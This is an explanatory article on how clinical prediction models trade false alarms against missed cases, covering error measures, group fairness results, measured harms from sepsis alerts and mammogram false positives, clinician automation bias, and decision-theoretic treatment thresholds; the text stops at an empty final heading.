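# Weighing false alarms against missed cases in clinical prediction

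## How a risk score produces two kinds of error

A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease now or to develop one later. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to treat, test or refer. SCORE2, for example, estimates a European adult's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and other models look for early diabetic eye damage in retinal scans. These models make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is a flagged patient who does not have the disease or will not develop it. A false negative, or missed case, is an unflagged patient who does have the disease or will develop it. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary drug or operation, while a missed case can leave a disease untreated.

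Flagging more people means missing fewer cases but raising more false alarms. Somebody therefore has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case. That decision also affects how the harm is divided among groups of patients, because many diseases are more common in some groups than in others. Statisticians, doctors and ethicists disagree about what would make the result fair.

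### From patient data to an action

Researchers build a model from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. In logistic regression, the traditional method, a computer assigns a weight to each item of information, such as age or the level of a protein in the blood. It chooses the weights that make the predicted risks fit those patients' outcomes as closely as possible. For a new patient, the model adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Machine-learning models combine the information in more complicated ways, and some work directly from an image or a heart tracing, but they too can produce a probability.

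Unlike blood pressure, this probability cannot be measured directly in the patient. Paulus and Kent (2020) point out in *Predictably unequal* that estimating a person's risk requires looking at other people who resemble that person in certain chosen respects. Two models that define resemblance differently can give the same patient very different risks.

To act on a predicted risk, clinicians need a threshold at or above which they flag or treat the patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation, suited to cancer, and a more conservative one. The usual threshold is 10%, so a woman with a 12% risk would have the advanced operation and a woman with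 an 8% risk would not. This threshold reflects a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

Some rules don't use a probability. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, count even a minimum age for mammography as an algorithm, and it produces the same two errors, false alarms and missed cases.

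### The four possible outcomes

Researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women who joined a study between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The 10% threshold divides the women into four groups.

| | Malignant tumour (434) | Benign tumour (460) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% or more: flagged (578) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Risk below 10%: not flagged (316) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

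All the basic measures of a model's errors come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all patients who have the condition | 434 of 894 (49%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| False negative rate | Share of patients with the condition whom the model does not flag | 20 of 434 (5%) |
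| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag | 296 of 460 (64%) |
| False positive rate | Share of patients without the condition whom the model flags | 164 of 460 (36%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | 414 of 578 (72%) |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition | 296 of 316 (94%) |

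The false positive rate of 36% is the share of women with benign tumours whom ADNEX flagged. It is easily confused with the share of flagged women who had benign tumours, which is 28%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that sensitivity and specificity start from the true outcome, which nobody knows yet when the model makes its prediction. The predictive values start from the prediction, so a woman whom the model has just flagged will mostly want to know the positive predictive value.

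Overall accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is 79% here. But this measure counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and Van Calster and colleagues warn against judging a medical model by it.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, has to be checked separately because none of these measures shows it directly. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 out of 100 people with a predicted risk of 10% have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration. Its predicted risks for the 894 women add up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, or 23% more. Underestimating risk in this way puts some patients below the threshold who should be above it. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the risks without changing the women's ranking, sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose and specificity fell.

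Lowering the threshold can only add people to the flagged group. Each added person who has the condition changes from a missed case to a true positive, and each one who doesn't changes from a true negative to a false alarm. With a threshold of zero, ADNEX would flag all 894 women, miss no cancers and raise 460 false alarms. If it flagged nobody, it would miss all 434 cancers and raise no false alarms. At the 10% threshold, it misses 20 cancers and raises 164 false alarms.

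A threshold that catches most cases can also produce many false alarms. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. At a deliberately cautious threshold of 20%, it catches 92.4% of the patients who go on to need admission, but it also flags 55.9% of those who do not. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once, so reducing both requires a model that better separates the two groups of patients.

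### False positives and overdiagnosis

Catching more true cases does not always help patients, because some diseases would never have harmed the people who have them. Correctly detecting such a disease is called overdiagnosis, which people often confuse with a false positive. In breast screening, a false positive is a suspicious finding on a mammogram that a biopsy or later follow-up shows to be benign. An overdiagnosed cancer is a real cancer that is so slow-growing or dormant that it would never have caused symptoms or death. Published estimates of its frequency range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025).

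In the four-cell table, an overdiagnosed patient counts as a true positive, so finding more harmless cancers makes a model look better, and none of the measures above would reveal the problem. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (2025) explains that doctors manage harmless and dangerous early cancers the same way because the two look the same at diagnosis. A false alarm usually ends when further tests come back clear, but an overdiagnosed patient may go on to have surgery or radiotherapy that cannot help them.

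### When a disease is more common in one group

Weighing the two errors is harder when a hospital uses the same model for two groups of patients and one group has more disease. Paulus and Kent illustrate this with a test that has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The table below gives the results for 100 people in each group, rounded to whole people.

| | Group with 20% prevalence | Group with 30% prevalence, same error rates | Group with 30% prevalence, same meaning of a result |
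|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| False negatives | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| False positives | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| True negatives | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 50% | about 63% | 50% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | about 6% | about 10% | about 6% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | about 39% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | about 10% |

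In the group with 20% prevalence, the test flags 16 of the 20 sick people and 16 of the 80 healthy ones, so a positive result means a 50% chance of disease. In the group with 30% prevalence, the same test flags 24 sick people and 14 healthy ones, so a positive result means a chance of about 63%. The test is just as accurate in both groups, but the second has more sick people to detect and fewer healthy people to flag by mistake. A doctor who handles every positive result the same way would overlook the resulting difference in risk.

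Suppose instead that the hospital wants a positive result to mean a 50% chance of disease in both groups, and a negative result to mean about a 6% chance. It would then have to flag people more readily in the group with 30% prevalence. The false positive rate in that group would rise from 20% to about 39%, and the false negative rate would fall by about half.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined two ways of requiring equal error rates:

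- **Equalised odds** requires that both the false negative rate and the false positive rate be the same in every group.
- **Equal opportunity** requires only that the false negative rate be the same in every group.

Keeping sensitivity and specificity at 80% in both groups satisfies both requirements, but keeping the meaning of a result constant satisfies neither. Hardt and colleagues had settings such as lending in mind, where equal opportunity means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In medicine, it means that people with a disease have the same chance of a positive result. This assumes that a positive result is good for a sick patient, much as a loan is good for a borrower, which is not true in cases of overdiagnosis, for example.

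The conflict in the table is not peculiar to these numbers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that if prevalence differs between two groups and prediction is imperfect, no risk score can be calibrated in both groups while also giving sick people the same average score in each group and healthy people the same average score in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the matching result for yes-or-no classifications: when prevalence differs, a test with the same positive predictive value in both groups cannot also have the same two error rates. She was studying scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but the result rests on an identity that holds for any test:

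false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the prevalence and PPV is the positive predictive value. With a prevalence of 20%, a predictive value of 50% and a false negative rate of 20%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, or 20%. With a prevalence of 30%, the same predictive value and a false negative rate of 10%, it gives 0.43 × 1 × 0.9, or about 39%. If the prevalence changes and the predictive value does not, at least one of the error rates has to change.

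Calibration and equal predictive value are closely related but different properties. Chouldechova notes that a score can be calibrated in both groups and still have different predictive values at a given threshold, because the flagged people in one group may score further above the threshold than those in the other. The two properties coincide when the score has only two levels, as in Paulus and Kent's example.

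Prevalence often differs widely between groups of patients. In the emergency department study, 56% of patients aged 65 or over needed admission, compared with 31% of younger patients. The model ranked patients by risk about equally well within each age group, but no choice of threshold could give both groups equal error rates and equal predictive values.

### What to compare between groups

No realistic model can meet every requirement at once, so someone has to choose among them. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, describe this as an unavoidable normative choice that depends on the problem. For most clinical purposes, they set aside the requirement to flag the same share of every group. If a disease is more common in women than in men, there is no reason to want the same share of positive results in both.

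In medicine, the two errors are almost never equally bad, which makes the choice harder. In the version of Paulus and Kent's example where a positive result means the same thing in both groups, healthy members of the group with 30% prevalence are nearly twice as likely to get a false alarm as healthy members of the other group, while its sick members are about half as likely to go undetected. The error rates alone don't show whether this group is better or worse off, because that also depends on what each error leads to. If a false alarm means one more blood test and a missed case means losing months of cancer treatment, the group may well be better off. If a false alarm leads to major surgery, it may be worse off.

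Kleinberg and colleagues suggested keeping the score calibrated and equalising average scores only among the people for whom errors are more harmful. Paulus and Kent doubt that unequal error rates are a fairness problem in every setting. They consider an unbiased model enough when a patient and a doctor are deciding together whether a statin is worthwhile, because both want the most accurate risk estimate they can get. Rationing is different because patients competing for a donor organ all want a high score, and one patient's gain is another's loss. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) takes the broader view that any difference in performance between groups deserves ethical scrutiny, but that some differences matter much more than others.

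Researchers have begun to judge the same model by more than one standard of fairness. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in children. It checks whether infected children of different races are equally likely to get a high-risk result, a standard called equal opportunity. It also compares expected utility, which measures how good the resulting decisions are for the children on average. A model can do well on one standard and badly on the other. When one error is worse than the other, researchers disagree about whether to compare groups by the rate of the worse error, the rates of both errors, or how well patients fare overall.

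## What each error costs a patient

A false alarm harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. A doctor who sees an alert may examine the patient and find nothing wrong, or may start antibiotics within the hour. A missed case harms the patient only if an alert would have led to earlier treatment and treating earlier would have helped. To measure either harm, researchers have to follow patients after the prediction.

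### False sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so many US hospitals run software that watches patients' records and alerts staff to possible cases. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released one such model in 2018. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. That is about seven false alarms for every case it caught.

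Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the threshold set at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and missed the other 40%. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new model is clearly better, but it still flags roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for each one with it.

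Staff see more false alarms than these figures suggest, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and can flag the same person many times. Wong and colleagues counted individual scores above the threshold and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately.

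Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. This cuts interruptions, but it can turn a false alarm into a missed case. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, a sepsis model's ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients fell almost to chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

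*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often an alert leads to antibiotics. The randomised trial took place on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021, and used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The rule ran silently on every ward at first, and the wards then switched to visible alerts in a random order. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises intensive care trials, reports that 81% of patients who triggered a visible alert received new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72% of those who triggered a silent one. Most flagged patients would therefore have had antibiotics anyway, and the visible alert may have led to new antibiotics for about nine in every 100.

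Across all 60,055 admissions, 0.6% of patients on wards with visible alerts caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics, compared with 0.5% on the other wards. After adjustment for timing and differences between wards, the odds of this infection were 30% higher with visible alerts. The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher. New drug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common with the alerts on. The trial didn't separate true alerts from false ones, and the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients during the trial, so these differences can't be attributed to false alarms alone.

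Studies of patients who turned out not to need antibiotics come closer to measuring that harm. *Adherence to stewardship recommendations for antibiotic discontinuation reduces antibiotic-associated adverse drug events* (Mulligan, Ismail and colleagues, 2024) is a retrospective study of 253 patients in hospitals near Chicago. Infection specialists had judged these patients unlikely to have a bacterial infection and had advised stopping treatment. Doctors stopped the drugs within 48 hours for 114 patients and continued them for the other 139. Side effects occurred in 9 of the patients who stopped (8%) and 34 of those who continued (24%), or about one extra patient with a side effect for every six who continued. The most common were nausea and changes in the blood. Doctors chose whom to keep treating, and the researchers who judged the side effects knew which group each patient was in, so the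 true difference could be smaller.

More serious harms are rarer and harder to attribute. *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Bae, Smith and Monogue, 2022) reviewed 218 emergency patients in Dallas who received these drugs for suspected sepsis in 2018. Of these patients, 79 (36%) had no bacterial infection, and nearly half of that group went home with more antibiotics. Within 90 days, 7 of the 218 had a *C. difficile* infection and 6 had an infection with drug-resistant bacteria, though the researchers could not tell whether the antibiotics caused these infections. Hospitals that speed up sepsis treatment rarely publish figures on such harms. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found only three papers that reported them. Two found no increase in harm, and in the third the rate of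 multidrug-resistant bacteria rose from 0.35% to 0.72%.

### How clinicians respond to a wrong flag

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether physicians do so when they can see the evidence. Their two online experiments had 223 physicians in the final samples. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

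| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 out of 100 | 67.6 out of 100 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51 out of 100 | 47.2 out of 100 |
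| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the wrong label acted like a false negative. Physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients labelled less sensitive, but from only 11% of the others. In the second, the drug did nothing, and a label of "highly sensitive" acted like a false positive. Physicians gave the drug to most of those patients and ended up believing that it worked. The researchers also asked about attitudes to AI in the first experiment, and physicians who trusted AI less were swayed just as much by the labels.

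The task was much simpler than working on a hospital ward. The physicians had no medical history to consult and only two options, and nobody had told them whether the AI system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. Still, the physicians had 60 outcomes to learn from, whereas feedback in practice is usually slower and less clear. For example, a doctor who gives antibiotics to a patient without sepsis may well credit the drug when the patient recovers.

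Training in AI may not stop physicians from following a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and about 70% chose to use ChatGPT. The group offered ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group offered answers without them.

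In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI system that was correct 73% of the time. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Explanations therefore improved accuracy by about 3 points on average, but they made misdiagnosis more likely for patients about whom the AI was wrong.

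Clinicians can also ignore alerts, and many alerts in the Saudi trial had little visible effect. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alerts for nearly three-quarters of flagged patients. But only 14% of these patients had a lactate test, a standard blood test in suspected sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% of patients with silent alerts. Ignoring a false alarm spares the patient unneeded care, but staff who see 24 false alerts for every true one may start to ignore the true ones too.

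Fear of missing a case, by contrast, leads clinicians to treat more patients. In *Clinicians' decision-making about broad-spectrum antibiotic prescribing for suspected maternal sepsis during childbirth*, 24 British clinicians said in interviews that they felt compelled to start antibiotics and considered drug reactions and resistance less of a risk than missing sepsis. Doctors treating newborns seem to make a similar judgement. *Incidence of Antibiotic Exposure for Suspected and Proven Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis* covers 103,492 births in the Netherlands between 2019 and 2021, where doctors started antibiotics in about 41 newborns for every one whose blood culture confirmed sepsis.

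### Preventive drugs for people who would have stayed well

With a model such as SCORE2, a false positive is a person who takes a drug for years to prevent a heart attack or stroke they would never have had. This person risks side effects and gets no benefit, but nobody can identify them in advance. Trials therefore measure benefits and side effects across everyone who takes the drug.

*Associations between statins and adverse events in primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Cai, Abel and colleagues, 2021) pooled 62 trials with about 120,000 participants, most of whom had no history of cardiovascular disease. For every 10,000 people who took a statin for a year, there were about 15 extra cases of muscle symptoms, 12 of kidney problems, 14 of eye conditions and 8 of liver problems. The drugs also prevented about 19 heart attacks and 9 strokes. Most of these side effects are much milder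 than a heart attack, so a false positive that leads a patient to take a statin usually does little harm.

McNeil, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Aspirin on Cardiovascular Events and Bleeding in the Healthy Elderly*, gave low-dose aspirin or a placebo to 19,114 healthy older people, most of them aged 70 or over. Each year, 8.6 per 1,000 people had major bleeding with aspirin and 6.2 with the placebo, a difference of about 24 per 10,000. Aspirin did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease. The harm of a false positive depends far more on which drug the patient is given than on which model produced the error.

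### False alarms on mammograms

After a suspicious mammogram, a woman may need more images, a repeat scan in six months or a biopsy. In *National Expenditure For False-Positive Mammograms And Breast Cancer Overdiagnoses Estimated At $4 Billion A Year*, Ong and Mandl (2015) analyzed US insurance claims from 2011 to 2013 for about 700,000 women aged 40 to 59. A false positive led to $852 of follow-up care on average. The estimated national cost was $4 billion a year, with about $2.8 billion from false positives and the rest from overdiagnosis.

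Insurers pay much but not all of this. A study commissioned in 2019 by Susan G. Komen, a breast cancer charity that campaigns for free follow-up tests, put the average cost to the patient at $234 for a diagnostic mammogram and $1,021 for a breast MRI scan.

Worry from a false alarm can outlast the follow-up tests. Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography*, followed Danish women for three years after screening. Six months after being told they did not have cancer, women with false positives reported changes in inner calm and outlook on life as large as those reported by women with breast cancer. After three years, they were still worse off than women whose mammograms had been normal.

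A false alarm may also discourage women from returning for screening. Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium Cohort*, using records of 3.5 million mammograms from about a million US women between 2005 and 2017. About one mammogram in ten was a false positive.

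| Result of the mammogram | Women who returned for their next screening |
|---|---|
| True negative | 77% |
| False positive, more images only | 75% |
| False positive, biopsy recommended | 67% |
| False positive, repeat scan in about six months | 61% |

A quick second look hardly changed whether women returned for screening. Returns fell most among women told to wait and have another scan, even though a biopsy is more invasive. Long uncertainty may discourage women more than a biopsy does, but the records don't include their reasons. Women who stay away lose the protection of later screening, so some of these false alarms will lead to cancers being found late, a harm that is missed when only the cost of biopsies is counted.

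### Delayed treatment for sepsis

The main evidence on late sepsis treatment comes from New York State, which requires hospitals to report how they treat sepsis. Seymour, Gesten and colleagues analysed nearly 50,000 emergency patients there in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (2017). Each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was associated with about 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. If the delay itself causes the increase, waiting three hours would raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 11%.

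The harm from delay varies widely around this average. *Antibiotic De-Escalation in the Intensive Care Unit* notes that, in the same data, an hour's delay made no significant difference to patients who did not need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. International guidelines from 2021 accordingly allow up to three hours to look for other explanations when a patient may have sepsis but is not in shock. *Mortality After Delay of Adequate Empiric Antimicrobial Treatment of Bloodstream Infection* also concludes that doctors may overestimate the harm of initially choosing the wrong antibiotic for low-risk patients.

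When a model misses a case, the doctor may still catch it. When the second version of Epic's sepsis model caught sepsis, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. A patient whose sepsis the model misses could lose roughly that much time, and many would lose less.

These figures allow a very rough comparison. If an alert adds antibiotics for nine in 100 flagged patients, and one in six of those nine has a side effect, 100 false alarms cause one or two side effects, most of them mild. If each of 100 missed cases delays treatment by three hours, about one more patient dies. By this estimate, a hospital should accept many false alarms to catch one more case. But the figures come from different hospitals and leave out antibiotic resistance and the time staff spend on alerts.

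Studies of whole alert systems have not settled whether they save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. In the Saudi trial, 3.2% of patients died on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on the others. The alerts appeared to lower the risk of death only after statistical adjustment, which put the reduction at 15%. That estimate depends on whether the adjustment correctly accounts for the pandemic and other changes over time.

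### Both errors in one trial

Breast screening has a cleaner measure of missed cases, the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram but others grew afterwards, so not all of them are errors. But unlike sensitivity, the rate does not improve just because screening finds more harmless cancers.

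*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that measured both errors. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains.

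| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the first row as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap of 11 could easily arise by chance. The trial was designed to check that AI did not make things worse, and on that it succeeded, as HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports. The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance, according to the figures given by epocrates, a medical reference service, although some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed.

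The AI-supported process detected more cancers without increasing false alarms, so it separated women with and without cancer better instead of just lowering the threshold. It also required less work from radiologists. With a specificity of 98.5%, about 15 in every 1,000 healthy women in each group had a false alarm, or roughly 790 women for every 80 or 90 interval cancers. The false positive rate was more than six times as high in the US study of women returning to screening, so the Swedish result may not hold in American clinics.

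### Why the same error costs some people more

Patients differ widely from these averages. Age affects both how often a model makes each error and how much harm the error does. Among patients without sepsis in the Boston study, Epic's model flagged fewer than 1% of those under 34 but 32% of those over 69. It missed 65% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 33% in the older one.

An unneeded antibiotic also poses a greater risk to older patients. *A Population-Based Cohort Study on the Association Between Oral Third-Generation Cephalosporins* used Japanese insurance data to study serious infections linked to antibiotics, mainly drug-resistant staphylococcus and *C. difficile*. Patients aged 75 or over had 3.6 times the rate of these infections that younger patients had. The rate was also higher in patients with heart failure, diabetes or kidney disease. These comparisons don't adjust for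 other differences between patients, and the groups with higher rates may have been sicker to begin with.

Many frail care home residents have bacteria in their urine without symptoms, and a positive urine test can lead to treatment they don't need. *Antibiotics versus no treatment for asymptomatic bacteriuria* combined four randomised studies with 303 participants and found that antibiotics did not reduce deaths and that those who received them were over five times as likely to have side effects. The studies were so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from just above 1 to nearly 30.

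Other medicines can make an ordinary drug dangerous. Patel, Shariff and colleagues (2013), in *Statin Toxicity From Macrolide Antibiotic Coprescription*, studied older people in Ontario who were prescribed an antibiotic while taking certain statins. Clarithromycin and erythromycin slow the breakdown of these statins in the body, but azithromycin does not. Patients who received either of the first two had about 25 more deaths per 10,000 within 30 days than those who received azithromycin. A false alarm that leads to clarithromycin is therefore riskier for a patient already taking one of these statins, which may have been prescribed because of an earlier false alarm.

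Insurance determines who pays for the follow-up. Many US plans have a deductible, an amount that patients must pay each year before the insurer contributes. After a false alarm, a woman who has already met her deductible may pay little for a breast MRI, while another woman on the same plan may pay the full price. Since 2026, federal rules have required most private plans to cover follow-up imaging and biopsies after a screening mammogram at no charge. The cost studies below predate these rules, but they still show what happens when patients have to pay.

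In a survey published in *Radiology* in 2023 by Ngo and colleagues, 21% of patients said they would skip further imaging after an abnormal mammogram if they had to pay a deductible. The share was about 32% among patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and 33% among Hispanic patients. People don't always do what they say they will, but insurance records also suggest that cost deters some patients. In *Patient Cost-Sharing and Utilization of Breast Cancer Diagnostic Imaging*, Hughes, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) examined claims from about 230,000 women. Women whose plans relied mainly on deductibles had 16 fewer follow-up imaging procedures per 1,000 women than those whose plans charged a percentage of each bill.

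A woman who skips follow-up after the model flags her for cancer saves money if the flag was false. If the flag was correct, her cancer stays untreated, just as if the model had missed it, but a study of the model's accuracy would still count her as a true positive.

Race can affect both the number of false alarms and how much harm each one causes. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial AI system on mammograms from 4,855 US women. None of the women had cancer, so every suspicious score was a false positive. The odds of a false positive were 50% higher for Black women than for white women, and 30% lower for Asian women than for white women. They were also 90% higher for women aged 71 to 80 than for those aged 51 to 60. The study tested the software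 alone, and a radiologist might have dismissed many of these false positives.

A lower rate of false alarms doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In the study by Miglioretti and colleagues, Asian and Hispanic women were the least likely to return for screening after a false positive. When the recommendation was a repeat scan in six months, their rate of return fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, compared with about 16 points for women overall. So although an Asian woman may be less likely than a white woman to get a false alarm from the AI system, she may be more likely to stop screening if she gets one.

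## The view that expected benefit to the patient should set the threshold

On one long-standing view, a doctor should treat a patient when the expected gain from treatment outweighs the expected harm, and should apply this rule to everyone. The rule can leave one group with more missed cases and another with more false alarms. Supporters accept this because evening out the errors would mean treating some patients who can expect more harm than good, or denying treatment to others who can expect to benefit.

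Pauker and Kassirer gave the rule its mathematical form for medicine in a 1975 article, *Therapeutic Decision Making*. They imagined a doctor who has an effective treatment for a disease but doesn't know whether the patient has it. Treatment would benefit a patient with the disease but harm one without it, for example by risking a complication. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, explain that the benefit and the harm are both differences in utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the patient. The idea that a choice should depend on both the probability and the utility of its results goes back to Bernoulli in the 18th century, and von Neumann and Morgenstern developed it in the 1940s.

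### Deriving the threshold

The rule needs a utility for each of the four possible outcomes.

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | a (true positive) | b (false positive) |
| Not treated | c (false negative) | d (true negative) |

For a patient whose risk of having the disease is p, the expected utility of treatment is pa + (1 − p)b. Without treatment, it is pc + (1 − p)d. The threshold t is the risk at which the two are equal:

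ta + (1 − t)b = tc + (1 − t)d

Putting the terms with t on one side and those with 1 − t on the other gives t(a − c) = (1 − t)(d − b), and so:

t / (1 − t) = (d − b) / (a − c)

Here d − b is the harm of treating a healthy person, and a − c is the benefit of treating a sick one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If the treatment is mild and the disease is serious, the harm is small compared with the benefit and the threshold is low.

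Suppose a healthy person has a utility of 100 without the drug and 99 with it, because of side effects. A sick person has a utility of 60 without the drug and 79 with it. The harm of treating a healthy person is 1 and the benefit of treating a sick person is 19, so t / (1 − t) is 1/19 and the threshold, t, is 5%.

| Predicted risk | Expected utility with the drug | Expected utility without the drug |
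|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| 5% | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 10% | 97.0 | 96.0 |

At a risk of 2%, the drug does more harm than good on average, and at 10% it does more good than harm. The 5% threshold corresponds to an exchange rate of 19, meaning that 19 false positives are together as bad as one missed case.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a third option, testing the patient first, which requires two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would leave the risk too low to justify treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the risk high enough to treat. For example, take a harmless test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and a drug worth giving at a risk of 5% or more.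 A positive result raises a risk of 1.3% to 5%, and a negative result lowers a risk of about 17% to 5%. The test is therefore worth doing only for patients whose risk is between 1.3% and 17%. If the test can cause harm, the range is narrower.

Doctors can't always supply the numbers these formulas need. Gouvernet and colleagues note that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find utilities hard to measure. A good decision can also turn out badly. In the example above, 2 in 100 people with a 2% risk have the disease, and the rule leaves them untreated. A missed case doesn't prove the rule wrong, because treating all 100 would have done more harm in total.

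### Net benefit

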